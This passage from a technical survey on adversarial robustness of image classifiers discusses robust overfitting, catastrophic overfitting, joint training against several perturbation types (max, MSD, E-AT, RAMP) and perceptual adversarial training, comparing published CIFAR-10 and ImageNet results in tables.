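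*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last checkpoint did not. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of them correctly. The model could still recognise the objects, but its decision boundary had moved closer to those images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links robust overfitting to ordinary overfitting through "over-memorisation", in which a network becomes highly confident about particular training images. In adversarial training, it becomes confident about the original image and its altered version together.

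### Remedies

Weight perturbation makes training harder by attacking the network's weights as well as its images. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in 2020 with the objective

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v\in V}\;\sum_i\;\max_{x_i'}\;\ell\left(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\right)$$

where w are the weights, v is a small change to them from an allowed set V, and x′ᵢ is the altered version of image i. After computing the adversarial images, the developer shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, with the size of the shift set in proportion to the weights themselves. The developer then works out the update at the shifted position. This favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss, and so works against a finely tuned fit to individual images. Yu and colleagues apply the shift only for images whose loss is below a threshold. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*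 (2022) reports that its own version and the original both narrow the gap considerably.

Smoothing methods soften labels, weights or predictions. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. Chen and colleagues (2021) combined softer labels from a teacher network with weights averaged over training. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it. Predictions on hard images have low confidence early in training, so the penalty discourages high-confidence predictions on them later.

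The table compares these remedies on CIFAR-10 with L∞ training at 8/255 and similar ResNet-18 networks. It lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. Yu and colleagues reported the last three rows, and Dong, Xu and colleagues reported the others.

| Training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Label smoothing | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Teacher labels and averaged weights | 50.4 | 49.8 |
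| Temporal ensembling | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (Yu and colleagues) | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| Weight perturbation on small-loss images | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| Loss scaling on small-loss images | 28.1 | 26.9 |

The remedies other than label smoothing and loss scaling raised final accuracy by about eight points. But their final accuracy was only about two points higher than that of an early-stopped model, so early stopping alone would have recovered most of the improvement.

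A small gap between the best and last checkpoints does not guarantee robustness, as loss scaling shows. This method multiplies the loss of well-fitted images to raise it to a fixed minimum. Under 20-step PGD, it appeared to eliminate robust overfitting, with accuracy of 56.90% at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last. Under AutoAttack, however, its best accuracy was 20 points below that of ordinary adversarial training. Yu and colleagues had expected such a weakness and used the method mainly to test their explanation.

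Extra images can improve robust accuracy more than either kind of remedy. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, their best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone. Robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over the final epochs, with large swings that they attributed more to noise in training than to overfitting. Later developers have used images from generative models in the same way.

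For ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the drop under PGD attacks was 8.2 points in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, 7.7 in those of Dong, Xu and colleagues, and 7.9 in those of Yu and colleagues. In papers from 2025 and 2026, the gap depends heavily on the training method and the budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. Its best and last checkpoints perform similarly, but its best checkpoint is only about as good as those of standard methods. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) again finds a clear gap at larger budgets and a milder one at 2/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which tests a newer way of updating the weights, warns that the last checkpoint can lose much of its union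 accuracy and still recommends early stopping.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure. To save computing time, some developers replace the multi-step attack in training with a single large step. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that this can work, but that training sometimes collapses: the model still resists the single-step attack but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks with the same perturbation budget. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with no sign of the collapse in the training loss.

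A developer can detect this collapse by running a stronger attack on the training images. That test doesn't detect robust overfitting, because the model really is robust on the images it has memorised. Rice and colleagues also found that preventing the collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. Their single-step training eventually collapsed with a step size of 10/255. A step size of 7/255 avoided the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training.

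Catastrophic overfitting doesn't explain poor transfer between perturbation types either. It makes a model vulnerable to adversarial examples inside the perturbation set used in training, which the single-step attack fails to find, whereas warped images lie outside that set.

### New images and new perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained MNIST model had no protection against L1 attacks, even though it showed no sign of robust overfitting. It resisted L∞ attacks on 91% of test digits, so there was little overfitting for early stopping to fix. Similarly, on ImageNet-100, mUAR fell at large L∞ training budgets while L∞ robustness on test images was still rising. If robust overfitting had caused that fall, L∞ robustness should have dropped too.

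To see whether the two problems develop together, researchers have to test models on unseen attack types throughout training. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 in *MultiRobustBench*. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs, saved a copy every five epochs, and tested the copies on nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The types were L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks, small shifts in pixel positions, colour changes, and LPIPS attacks. LPIPS measures the difference between two images by comparing a trained network's internal responses to them, which matches human judgement better than pixel distances do.

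They scored each model with a competitiveness ratio, which, like the UAR, compares the model's accuracy under an attack with that of a model trained on the attack. For each attack type, they took the lowest ratio over the 20 strengths. When they trained on LPIPS attacks, the LPIPS score began to fall after about epoch 100, which is robust overfitting. The scores for most of the other types were highest at the last epoch, so continued training made the model less robust to the attack it trained on but more robust to most of the attacks it had never seen.

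The exception was elastic warping, whose score fell during training. The curves hardly changed when Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks to the training, so the decline can't simply be due to the model never having seen warped images. This makes overfitting to the LPIPS perturbation type a less likely explanation.

For models trained on L∞ or L2 attacks, Dai and colleagues report only scores that combine all nine attack types. The average ratio generally rose throughout training, while the ratio for the most damaging attack fell sharply within the first 50 epochs and then stayed roughly constant. Part of that fall is expected, because an untrained network guesses and is right about 10% of the time under any attack. But the weakness to the worst attack was present well before epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting usually starts on CIFAR-10.

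Dai and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on attacks it had trained on with its accuracy on other attacks of similar difficulty, and found that the largest differences grew with longer training. A model can therefore improve on average over many attack types while its accuracy becomes more uneven across them.

All of this comes from one study of one architecture on small images. To save computing time, the study used weaker L∞ and L2 attacks than the benchmark's main tests, and it did not include rotation, fog or snow attacks. The results are good evidence that robust overfitting and poor transfer can move in opposite directions, but they don't show how often this happens.

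The remedies have mostly been tested on the same perturbation type used in training. Yu and colleagues found that weight perturbation improved L∞ robustness in L∞ training and L2 robustness in L2 training, but these results don't measure transfer to unseen types. Dai and colleagues tested extra data on unseen types by adding a million generated images to LPIPS training. The lowest ratio improved for LPIPS, L∞, L2, L1 and JPEG attacks, did not improve for elastic warping, and dropped significantly for colour changes and small pixel shifts.

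Early stopping can even reduce transfer. In the LPIPS experiment, a developer who kept the checkpoint with the best LPIPS score would have lost some robustness to most of the other perturbation types. Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on those other types would avoid the loss, but those types would then no longer be unforeseen.

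## Does training against several perturbation types at once solve the problem?

Training one classifier against several perturbation types gives it useful robustness to all of them. However, it usually resists each type less well than a classifier trained on that type alone, and an attacker can do more damage by combining two types in one image. Across experiments, the gain in robustness to types left out of training ranges from almost none to moderate.

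### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

A developer could train a separate network for each type and combine them. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such a combination may resist neither type, even if each network resists its own. They instead trained a single network and ran a separate attack for each type on every training image. Let A_k(x) be image x after the attack for type k, with K types in all. Their "max" strategy trains only on the most damaging version of each image:

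$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{k}\;L(\theta,\,A_k(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Their "avg" strategy trains on all the versions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\theta,\,A_k(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Suppose the L∞ attack raises the loss on an image to 2.0 and the L1 attack raises it to 1.5. The max strategy trains only on the L∞ version, while the avg strategy trains on both. Max therefore targets union accuracy, and avg targets average accuracy. Both strategies run every attack on every image, so the computation they require grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

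The details of the training attack matter even for a single perturbation type. Each step of Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack changes only a small share of the values in an image. When they kept that share fixed during training, the network overfitted to it and was not robust to L1 attacks in general. They solved this by choosing the share at random, between 0.5% and 20%, for each attack.

The table gives union accuracy in percent. The last column is the highest union accuracy possible if robustness to one type did not reduce robustness to another. On CIFAR-10, for example, separate networks reached 71.0% under L∞ attacks and 66.2% under L1 attacks, so a single network that matched both could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%.

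| Dataset and types | Best single-type training | Avg | Max | No trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and L1 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and rotation-translation | 8.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST: L∞ and rotation-translation | 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| MNIST: L∞, L1 and L2 | 6.8 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 71.8 |

Joint training helped most when robustness transferred least between perturbation types, as with L∞ noise and rotation. A single network learned to resist both on about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images. The loss in union accuracy from combining types was five to eight points in the first three rows. The loss was much larger for the three pixel-based types on MNIST, partly because thresholds cause gradient masking on that dataset.

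On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained networks classified every training image correctly under attack, so all their errors came from failing to generalise to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they fail to find features that resist both perturbation types. They also found that, on a given image, a network tends to resist either every type or none. With max training on L∞ and L1, the network correctly classified 62.5% of test images under L1 attacks and 61.1% under both kinds, so it also resisted L∞ attacks on nearly every image where it resisted L1 attacks. Some images may be easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

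Part of the lost accuracy may come from the training method, because a better solution existed for one of the pairs of perturbation types. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could check for these pixels and send the image to the rotation-trained network if it finds any, and to the L∞-trained network otherwise. Its average accuracy over the two types would be about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the avg network. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the avg network's failure to learn this rule may reflect a limit of adversarial training. The rule would be a poor defence in practice, though, because an attacker could add noise to a slightly rotated image, which the program would send to the network with no L∞ robustness.

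### Choosing the type at every step

The max strategy compares the attacks only after each has finished. Maini and colleagues argue that this limits each attack to searching its own perturbation set. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), replaces the separate attacks with a single one. For L∞, L2 and L1, it works as follows.

1. Start with no change to the image, so δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
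3. Take one step of each type from the current δ.
4. Project each of the three results onto the perturbation set for its own type.
5. Compute the loss for all three and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.
6. Return to the second step. After 50 rounds, train the network on the final image.

In symbols, with v_p for the step of type p and Π_p for the projection onto its set, each round computes

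$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\left(\delta^{t}+v_p(\delta^{t})\right)\ \text{for each } p,\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{t+1},\,y)$$

The MSD search can begin with L∞ steps and switch to L1 steps if those become more damaging. Every round ends with a projection onto one of the sets, so the final image always stays within the budget of at least one perturbation type. MSD saves time because the three steps share one gradient. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that an epoch took 306 seconds with MSD, 466 with max and 151 with ordinary L∞ training.

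Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. On MNIST, MSD again did best, with 58.4%, but the order of the two older strategies reversed, with max at 42.1% and avg at 34.9%.

Croce and Hein later trained the same kind of network with nearly the same budgets (8/255 instead of 0.03 for L∞) and got a different ranking. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, with Maini and colleagues' results under 2020 and Croce and Hein's under 2021.

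| Training | L∞ (2020) | L1 (2020) | Union (2020) | L∞ (2021) | L1 (2021) | Union (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 42.5 | 54.0 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Max | 44.9 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 48.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

MSD's 12-point lead over max disappeared in the later experiment. Most of the change came from max, whose accuracy under L1 attacks was nine points higher than in 2020. The low 2020 score therefore seems to reflect how that network was trained rather than a flaw in the max strategy.

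MSD may still be easier to use. Maini and colleagues tried many combinations of step sizes on MNIST. About 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the max runs exceeded 40%. They had to adjust the attacks by hand to get good results from the max and avg strategies. On CIFAR-10, for instance, they reduced the L2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3 for both.

### Which union accuracies can we compare?

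Tramèr and Boneh reported 61.1% for max on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the MSD network, but they used a weaker attacker and a network about four times as large, so the higher figure does not mean that their network was more robust. Their attacker could choose between two perturbation types instead of three. The L∞ budget was 4/255, about half the 0.03 that Maini and colleagues used, and the L1 budget was 7.8 instead of 12.

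Maini and colleagues also used MSD to train another network of similar size on L∞ and L1 at the smaller budgets. It reached 63.2%, two points above max and three below the 66.2% expected with no trade-off. The lead over max is weak evidence because they copied the max result from the earlier paper and could only approximate its tests. The choice of tests can change the score by more than two points. One MSD network for MNIST scored 65.2% in tests modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's, but 58.4% when Maini and colleagues used more attacks and restarted them ten times.

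Union accuracy also doesn't show all the robustness lost by combining types. In Croce and Hein's experiments, networks trained on a single type and attacked with that type reached 48.1% accuracy for L∞, 68.7% for L2 and 59.5% for L1. L∞ is the hardest of these, so union accuracy could not exceed 48.1% unless L∞ robustness improved. The max network's union accuracy of 44.0% was only 4.1 points below that limit, but its accuracy under L1 attacks was 11 points lower than the L1-trained network's.

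### Mixing two types in one image

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses only one perturbation type on each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested what they call an affine attack, which combines two types on the same image. The attacker chooses a fraction β, then applies one type at up to β times its usual limit and the other at up to 1 − β times its limit. With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and shift it by up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, while also adding L∞ noise of up to 2/255 instead of 4/255. When β is 0 or 1, the attack uses only one type.

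They used this attack on the networks that they had trained with the max strategy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and types | One type per image | Mixed types |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST: L∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8 | 62.6 |

Mixing L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy by 3 points, while mixing L∞ noise with rotation lowered it by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on MNIST.

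Tramèr and Boneh explain the difference using linear classifiers, which add up the pixel values with fixed weights and base their answer on the sign of the total. Suppose that the full L∞ budget can lower the total for the correct answer by at most D_∞, and the full L1 budget can lower it by at most D₁. Half the budget does half the damage, so a mixture lowers the total by at most

$$\beta D_\infty+(1-\beta)D_1\;\le\;\max(D_\infty,D_1)$$

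The more damaging type alone is therefore at least as effective as any mixture. A neural network is roughly linear for small changes to an image, which fits the small drop in the first row.

Rotation and translation don't follow this rule, because half the movement can do more than half the damage. In the artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones, a small movement can shift the strong feature from its usual position, and the attacker can then use the rest of the allowed perturbation for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers that rely most on the strong feature, mixing movement and noise is strictly more damaging than using either alone.

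A mixture of two known types can thus act like a new type. The developer could add mixtures to the training, but their number grows quickly with the number of types. The eight attacks in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, for example, form 28 pairs. The affine attack also splits one budget between its two types, so an attacker free to use the full budget for each could do at least as much damage.

### Cheaper training

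Joint training of a large network takes a lot of compute if every attack is run on every image. Croce and Hein reduced the compute by starting from a network that was already robust to one perturbation type and running only one attack per batch.

Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), uses L∞ and L1 attacks and leaves out L2. It relies on their earlier result for linear classifiers, by which L∞ and L1 robustness at budgets of 8/255 and 12 also covers L2 changes of up to about 0.62, more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For each batch, E-AT picks attack p, either L∞ or L1, with probability

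$$P(p)=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

where e_p is the network's recent error rate under that attack during training. If the network fails on 60% of images under L1 attacks and 40% under L∞ attacks, E-AT uses L1 attacks for about 60% of batches. The weaker side gets more training because it does more to determine the union accuracy.

To compare E-AT with the other methods, Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L∞-robust ResNet-18, training it for three more epochs on CIFAR-10.

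| Fine-tuning method | Union accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (L∞ training only) | 7.7 | 151 |
| One of the three types at random per batch | 41.0 | 161 |
| Avg | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 42.2 | 160 |

E-AT matched max with about a third of the computation. Three epochs of fine-tuning also brought the network within two points of the 44.0% reached by training from scratch with max. But fine-tuning an undefended network gave poor robustness and low accuracy on unaltered images.

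Fine-tuning takes little compute, which made much larger networks practical. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L∞-robust WideResNet-70-16 for three epochs and raised its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.1% to 51.2%, the highest they knew of at the time. Its accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. The improvement over the ResNet-18's 44.0% isn't evidence that E-AT is better than max, because the larger network also trained on 500,000 extra images. On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 0.0% to 21.7% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 62.9% to 58.0%. The ImageNet perturbation budgets were 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

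Leaving out L2 can fail when the other two budgets don't cover it. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 1.5, far above the 0.62 limit. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT then had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max. The limit is only a rough guide for neural networks, though. When Jiang and Singh instead lowered the L∞ budget to 2/255, the limit derived for linear classifiers fell to about 0.31, but the E-AT network still classified 64.1% of images correctly under L2 attacks of 0.5, about the same as the max network's 63.6%.

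### Keeping the robustness a network already has

Fine-tuning on a new perturbation type can quickly reduce robustness to the old one. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the WideResNet-70-16 only on L1 attacks, its accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2% under L1 attacks but fell from 65.6% to 33.9% under L∞ attacks. E-AT reduces this loss by fine-tuning on both attack types.

Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, tries to reduce it further. For each image, it makes an L∞ version and an L1 version and trains on the more damaging one, as max does. It then finds the images whose L∞ version the network classifies correctly, and penalises the network if its predictions for the L1 versions differ from those for the L∞ versions. The loss is

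$$L_{\max}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\infty^{(i)}\,\Vert\,p_1^{(i)}\right)$$

Here n_c is the number of correctly classified L∞ versions in the batch, p_∞ and p₁ are the predicted probabilities for the two versions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty is meant to extend the network's correct answers on L∞ versions to the L1 versions of the same images.

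RAMP also uses ordinary training to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In each epoch, it makes an ordinary update and an adversarial update from the same starting weights. It then compares the directions of the two updates in each layer, discards the ordinary update in layers where they conflict, and averages what remains with the adversarial update.

The WideResNet-70-16 reached 53.3% union accuracy with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT in the same tests. An ImageNet transformer reached 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, although RAMP lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by a further 2.4 points. Jiang and Singh described both RAMP results as the state of the art in 2024.

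RAMP's advantage over max is less clear. For the large networks, Jiang and Singh compared RAMP only with E-AT. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP scored 44.6% and max 44.0%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. In fine-tuning with the two unusual sets of budgets, RAMP led max by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Its lead over E-AT on ImageNet is also uncertain. Jiang and Singh measured 17.8% for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with E-AT, but Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% for the same starting network, which is higher than RAMP's 20.9%. The two E-AT results may differ because Jiang and Singh tested with the full AutoAttack and Croce and Hein used only part of it.

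### Does joint training help against types left out of it?

Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that work on joint training generally tests models on the perturbation types used in training. A high union accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen perturbations. In the first version of ImageNet-UA, from 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues reported that adding L∞ attacks to L2 training raised the mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. They concluded that training against more attacks does not easily improve robustness to unforeseen ones.

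Croce and Hein got a more positive result on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, separately and jointly, and tested them on eight other attacks. Three of these change only part of the image: a limited number of pixels (L0), a patch, or a frame around the edge. The other five are optimised fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping and JPEG perturbations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

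| Attack | Undefended | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Max | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0) | 0.1 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 40.9 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 8.1 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 41.3 | 34.6 | 37.7 |
| Frame | 2.6 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 44.9 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
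| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| **Average** | **12.2** | **30.5** | **29.6** | **34.9** | **39.7** | **40.4** |
| **Union** | **0.0** | **2.0** | **4.5** | **8.6** | **15.3** | **15.9** |

E-AT averaged 40.4%, 5.5 points more than the best network trained on a single type, and nearly doubled that network's union accuracy. Most of this gain comes from combining strengths that the single-type networks already had. L1 training protects against changes to a few pixels and L∞ training protects against snow and Gabor noise, while E-AT comes close to the better of the two on each. Picking the best single-type network for each attack would give an average of 40.8%, almost the same as E-AT alone. E-AT clearly beat every single-type network only on frames and JPEG.

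At least one of the eight attacks still fooled the E-AT network on about 84% of the test images. The network also did worse in fog than the undefended network, as did every other adversarially trained network in the table.

Jiang and Singh found smaller average gains with a different set of six attacks. Networks trained on one type had average accuracies between 46.2% and 47.5%, compared with 49.4% for E-AT, 49.6% for max and 50.9% for RAMP. Union accuracy rose from 19.1% for the best single-type network to 26.1% for RAMP. These scores are not comparable with Croce and Hein's, because the set has no patches or frames and some attacks that share a name seem to be milder. Under the JPEG attack, for example, the L∞-trained network scored 33.4% in these tests and 5.1% in Croce and Hein's.

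The choice of training perturbations may explain why ImageNet-UA showed almost no gain. An L2-trained ImageNet-100 network already had much of the L∞ robustness that direct training gives, so adding L∞ attacks to its training helped little. L∞ and L1 training protect against very different changes, so each can add robustness that the other lacks. The choice of metric also matters, because mUAR is an average, while the largest gains on CIFAR-10 were in union accuracy. No experiment has separated these explanations from the differences in dataset and network.

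Protection is easier to achieve against a left-out type that lies between the training types. When Maini and colleagues removed L2 from MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under L2 PGD attacks fell by only about two points. This agrees with the geometric argument behind E-AT, but that argument does not extend to fog or rotation. Maini and colleagues say there is no principled reason to expect protection beyond the types used in training.

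For common corruptions, training on L2 alone worked better than joint training. In Maini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, the L2-trained network had 82.7% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for avg, 74.2% for MSD, 70.8% for max and 66.0% for an undefended network. In Croce and Hein's tests, L2 training also scored higher than joint training, with 79.2% compared with 71.3% for both max and E-AT. Their undefended network scored 71.6%, slightly above both joint methods.

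## Can a classifier be trained to resist perturbations it has never seen?

Developers have so far been able to give classifiers only modest robustness to perturbation types missing from their training. They have tried training on a much broader set of perturbations, penalising networks whose internal features change too easily, refusing to classify doubtful images, and cleaning images before classifying them. In the 2023 ImageNet-UA tests on 100 classes, the best specialised method averaged 29.5% accuracy under eight held-out attacks (the UA2 score), compared with 25.0% for ordinary L2 training.

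### Letting a network measure the change

Pixel distances are a poor guide to what people notice, so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed training against all changes that a person would barely notice, whatever their type. This method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), approximates human perception with LPIPS, a distance that compares a trained network's internal responses to two images.

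Each layer of such a network outputs a grid, with a list of numbers at every position. To compute LPIPS, one rescales each list to a length of 1 and divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the grid, so that large layers don't dominate. Joining the results from all the chosen layers gives one long vector φ(x) for image x. The distance between two images is then

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

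The attack still alters pixels and uses the internal responses only to measure the change, unlike latent adversarial training, which alters the internal responses directly.

Projecting an image back onto an LPIPS budget is slow, because the distance itself comes from a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built an attack that replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Their Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) looks for the altered image x̃ that maximises

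$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

Here 𝓛 is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the budget ε. The full attack tries five values of λ and projects the result back within the budget if it is still over. PAT uses a faster version. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and set aside those that the network already misclassifies. It trains on these unaltered.
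2. Add faint random noise to the others.
3. Take ten steps that raise the expression above. Over the ten steps, λ grows roughly from 1 to 10 and the steps shrink, so the search first looks for damage and then pulls the image back towards the budget.
4. Train on the altered images with their original labels.

The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training, or a separate network trained beforehand. For the separate network, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier. They checked the distance against human judgement by showing people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asking whether they were the same. Across seven attacks at three budgets each, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This supports using LPIPS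 to compare attacks on average, though it is weaker evidence about individual images.

### Five attacks left out of training

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ImageNet-100 models against five attacks, none of which was used in PAT: L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv (which warps the image) and ReColorAdv (which replaces its colours with similar ones). The budgets were 4 for L∞ and 1,200 for L2 on the 0–255 scale. Figures are accuracies in percent.

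| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, distance from the classifier | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

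PAT had more than twice the union accuracy of L2 training and similar accuracy on unaltered images. All of the improvement came from higher accuracy against the warping and recolouring attacks. Against the other three attacks, L2 training did about as well as either version of PAT.

PAT's advantage in average accuracy is smaller than the published averages suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the L2-trained model averages 31.5% over attacks it had not trained on, about 15 points below PAT. But its accuracies under those four attacks in their table average 39.2%, about seven points below PAT. The published means for models trained on one attack type seem to divide the sum over the unseen attacks by the number of all attacks, which counts accuracy on the trained type as zero. On CIFAR-10, the same correction raises the L2-trained model's mean from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 48.5%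 for the better PAT model. The union accuracies don't have this problem.

On CIFAR-10, with four attacks instead of five, PAT reached a union accuracy of 27.8% using AlexNet and 21.9% using the classifier's own distance. The max strategy, which trained on all four test attacks, reached 21.4% and took about four times as long to train. So PAT matched or beat max without training on the test attacks, but the AlexNet version classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for max.

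PAT was more accurate against StAdv attacks than training on StAdv was, at 64.5% versus 53.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better because it trained on a broader range of changes. When they doubled the budget in StAdv training, accuracy at the original budget rose to 76.1%, which supports their explanation. The result also shows that models trained directly on an attack are a weak benchmark if the training budget is no larger than the test budget.

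PAT also helped with common corruptions. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how many more errors a model makes on corrupted images than on clean ones, relative to AlexNet. On the ImageNet-100 version of the corruption benchmark, PAT scored 0.37 and L2 training scored 0.41 (lower is better). But on the weather corruptions, PAT scored 0.60, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.56.

### How unforeseen were they?

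PAT did not train explicitly on any of the five attacks, but its perturbation set includes many of the changes they can produce. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* points out this overlap and notes that the LPIPS attack is also the strongest of those tested. Laidlaw and colleagues intended the overlap, since they describe the older perturbation types as nearly contained in the set of changes people can't see. They don't claim protection against visible changes, such as a patch covering part of the image.

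The training and test perturbations overlap only partly. On CIFAR-10, the four test attacks moved images by an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, which is 13% over the training budget of 1. When distance was measured with the classifier itself, the average was 0.88, or 76% over the budget of 0.5. The 76% figure overstates the gap between training and test perturbations, because the training attack has no final projection and often exceeds its budget.

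Small changes in how far the training attack reached had large effects. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the projection, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8% and accuracy under StAdv fell from 46.4% to 17.9%. PAT still beat L2 training, which scored 4.0% and 7.8%, but it lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10. The method seems to work mainly by training on a set that includes, or nearly includes, other perturbation types. These tests barely measure how well it protects against changes far outside that set.

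PAT was not reliably robust inside its own set either. Against the full LPA attack with an AlexNet budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 model trained at a budget of 1 had 9.8% accuracy, about chance. The best ImageNet-100 model had 2.4%. The fast attack used in training must have missed many harmful changes that a more careful search finds. LPA's changes are somewhat easier to see than those of most other attacks, which may partly explain its strength. People called 27% of its ImageNet-100 image pairs different, compared with 12% for L2 attacks and 4% for identical pairs.

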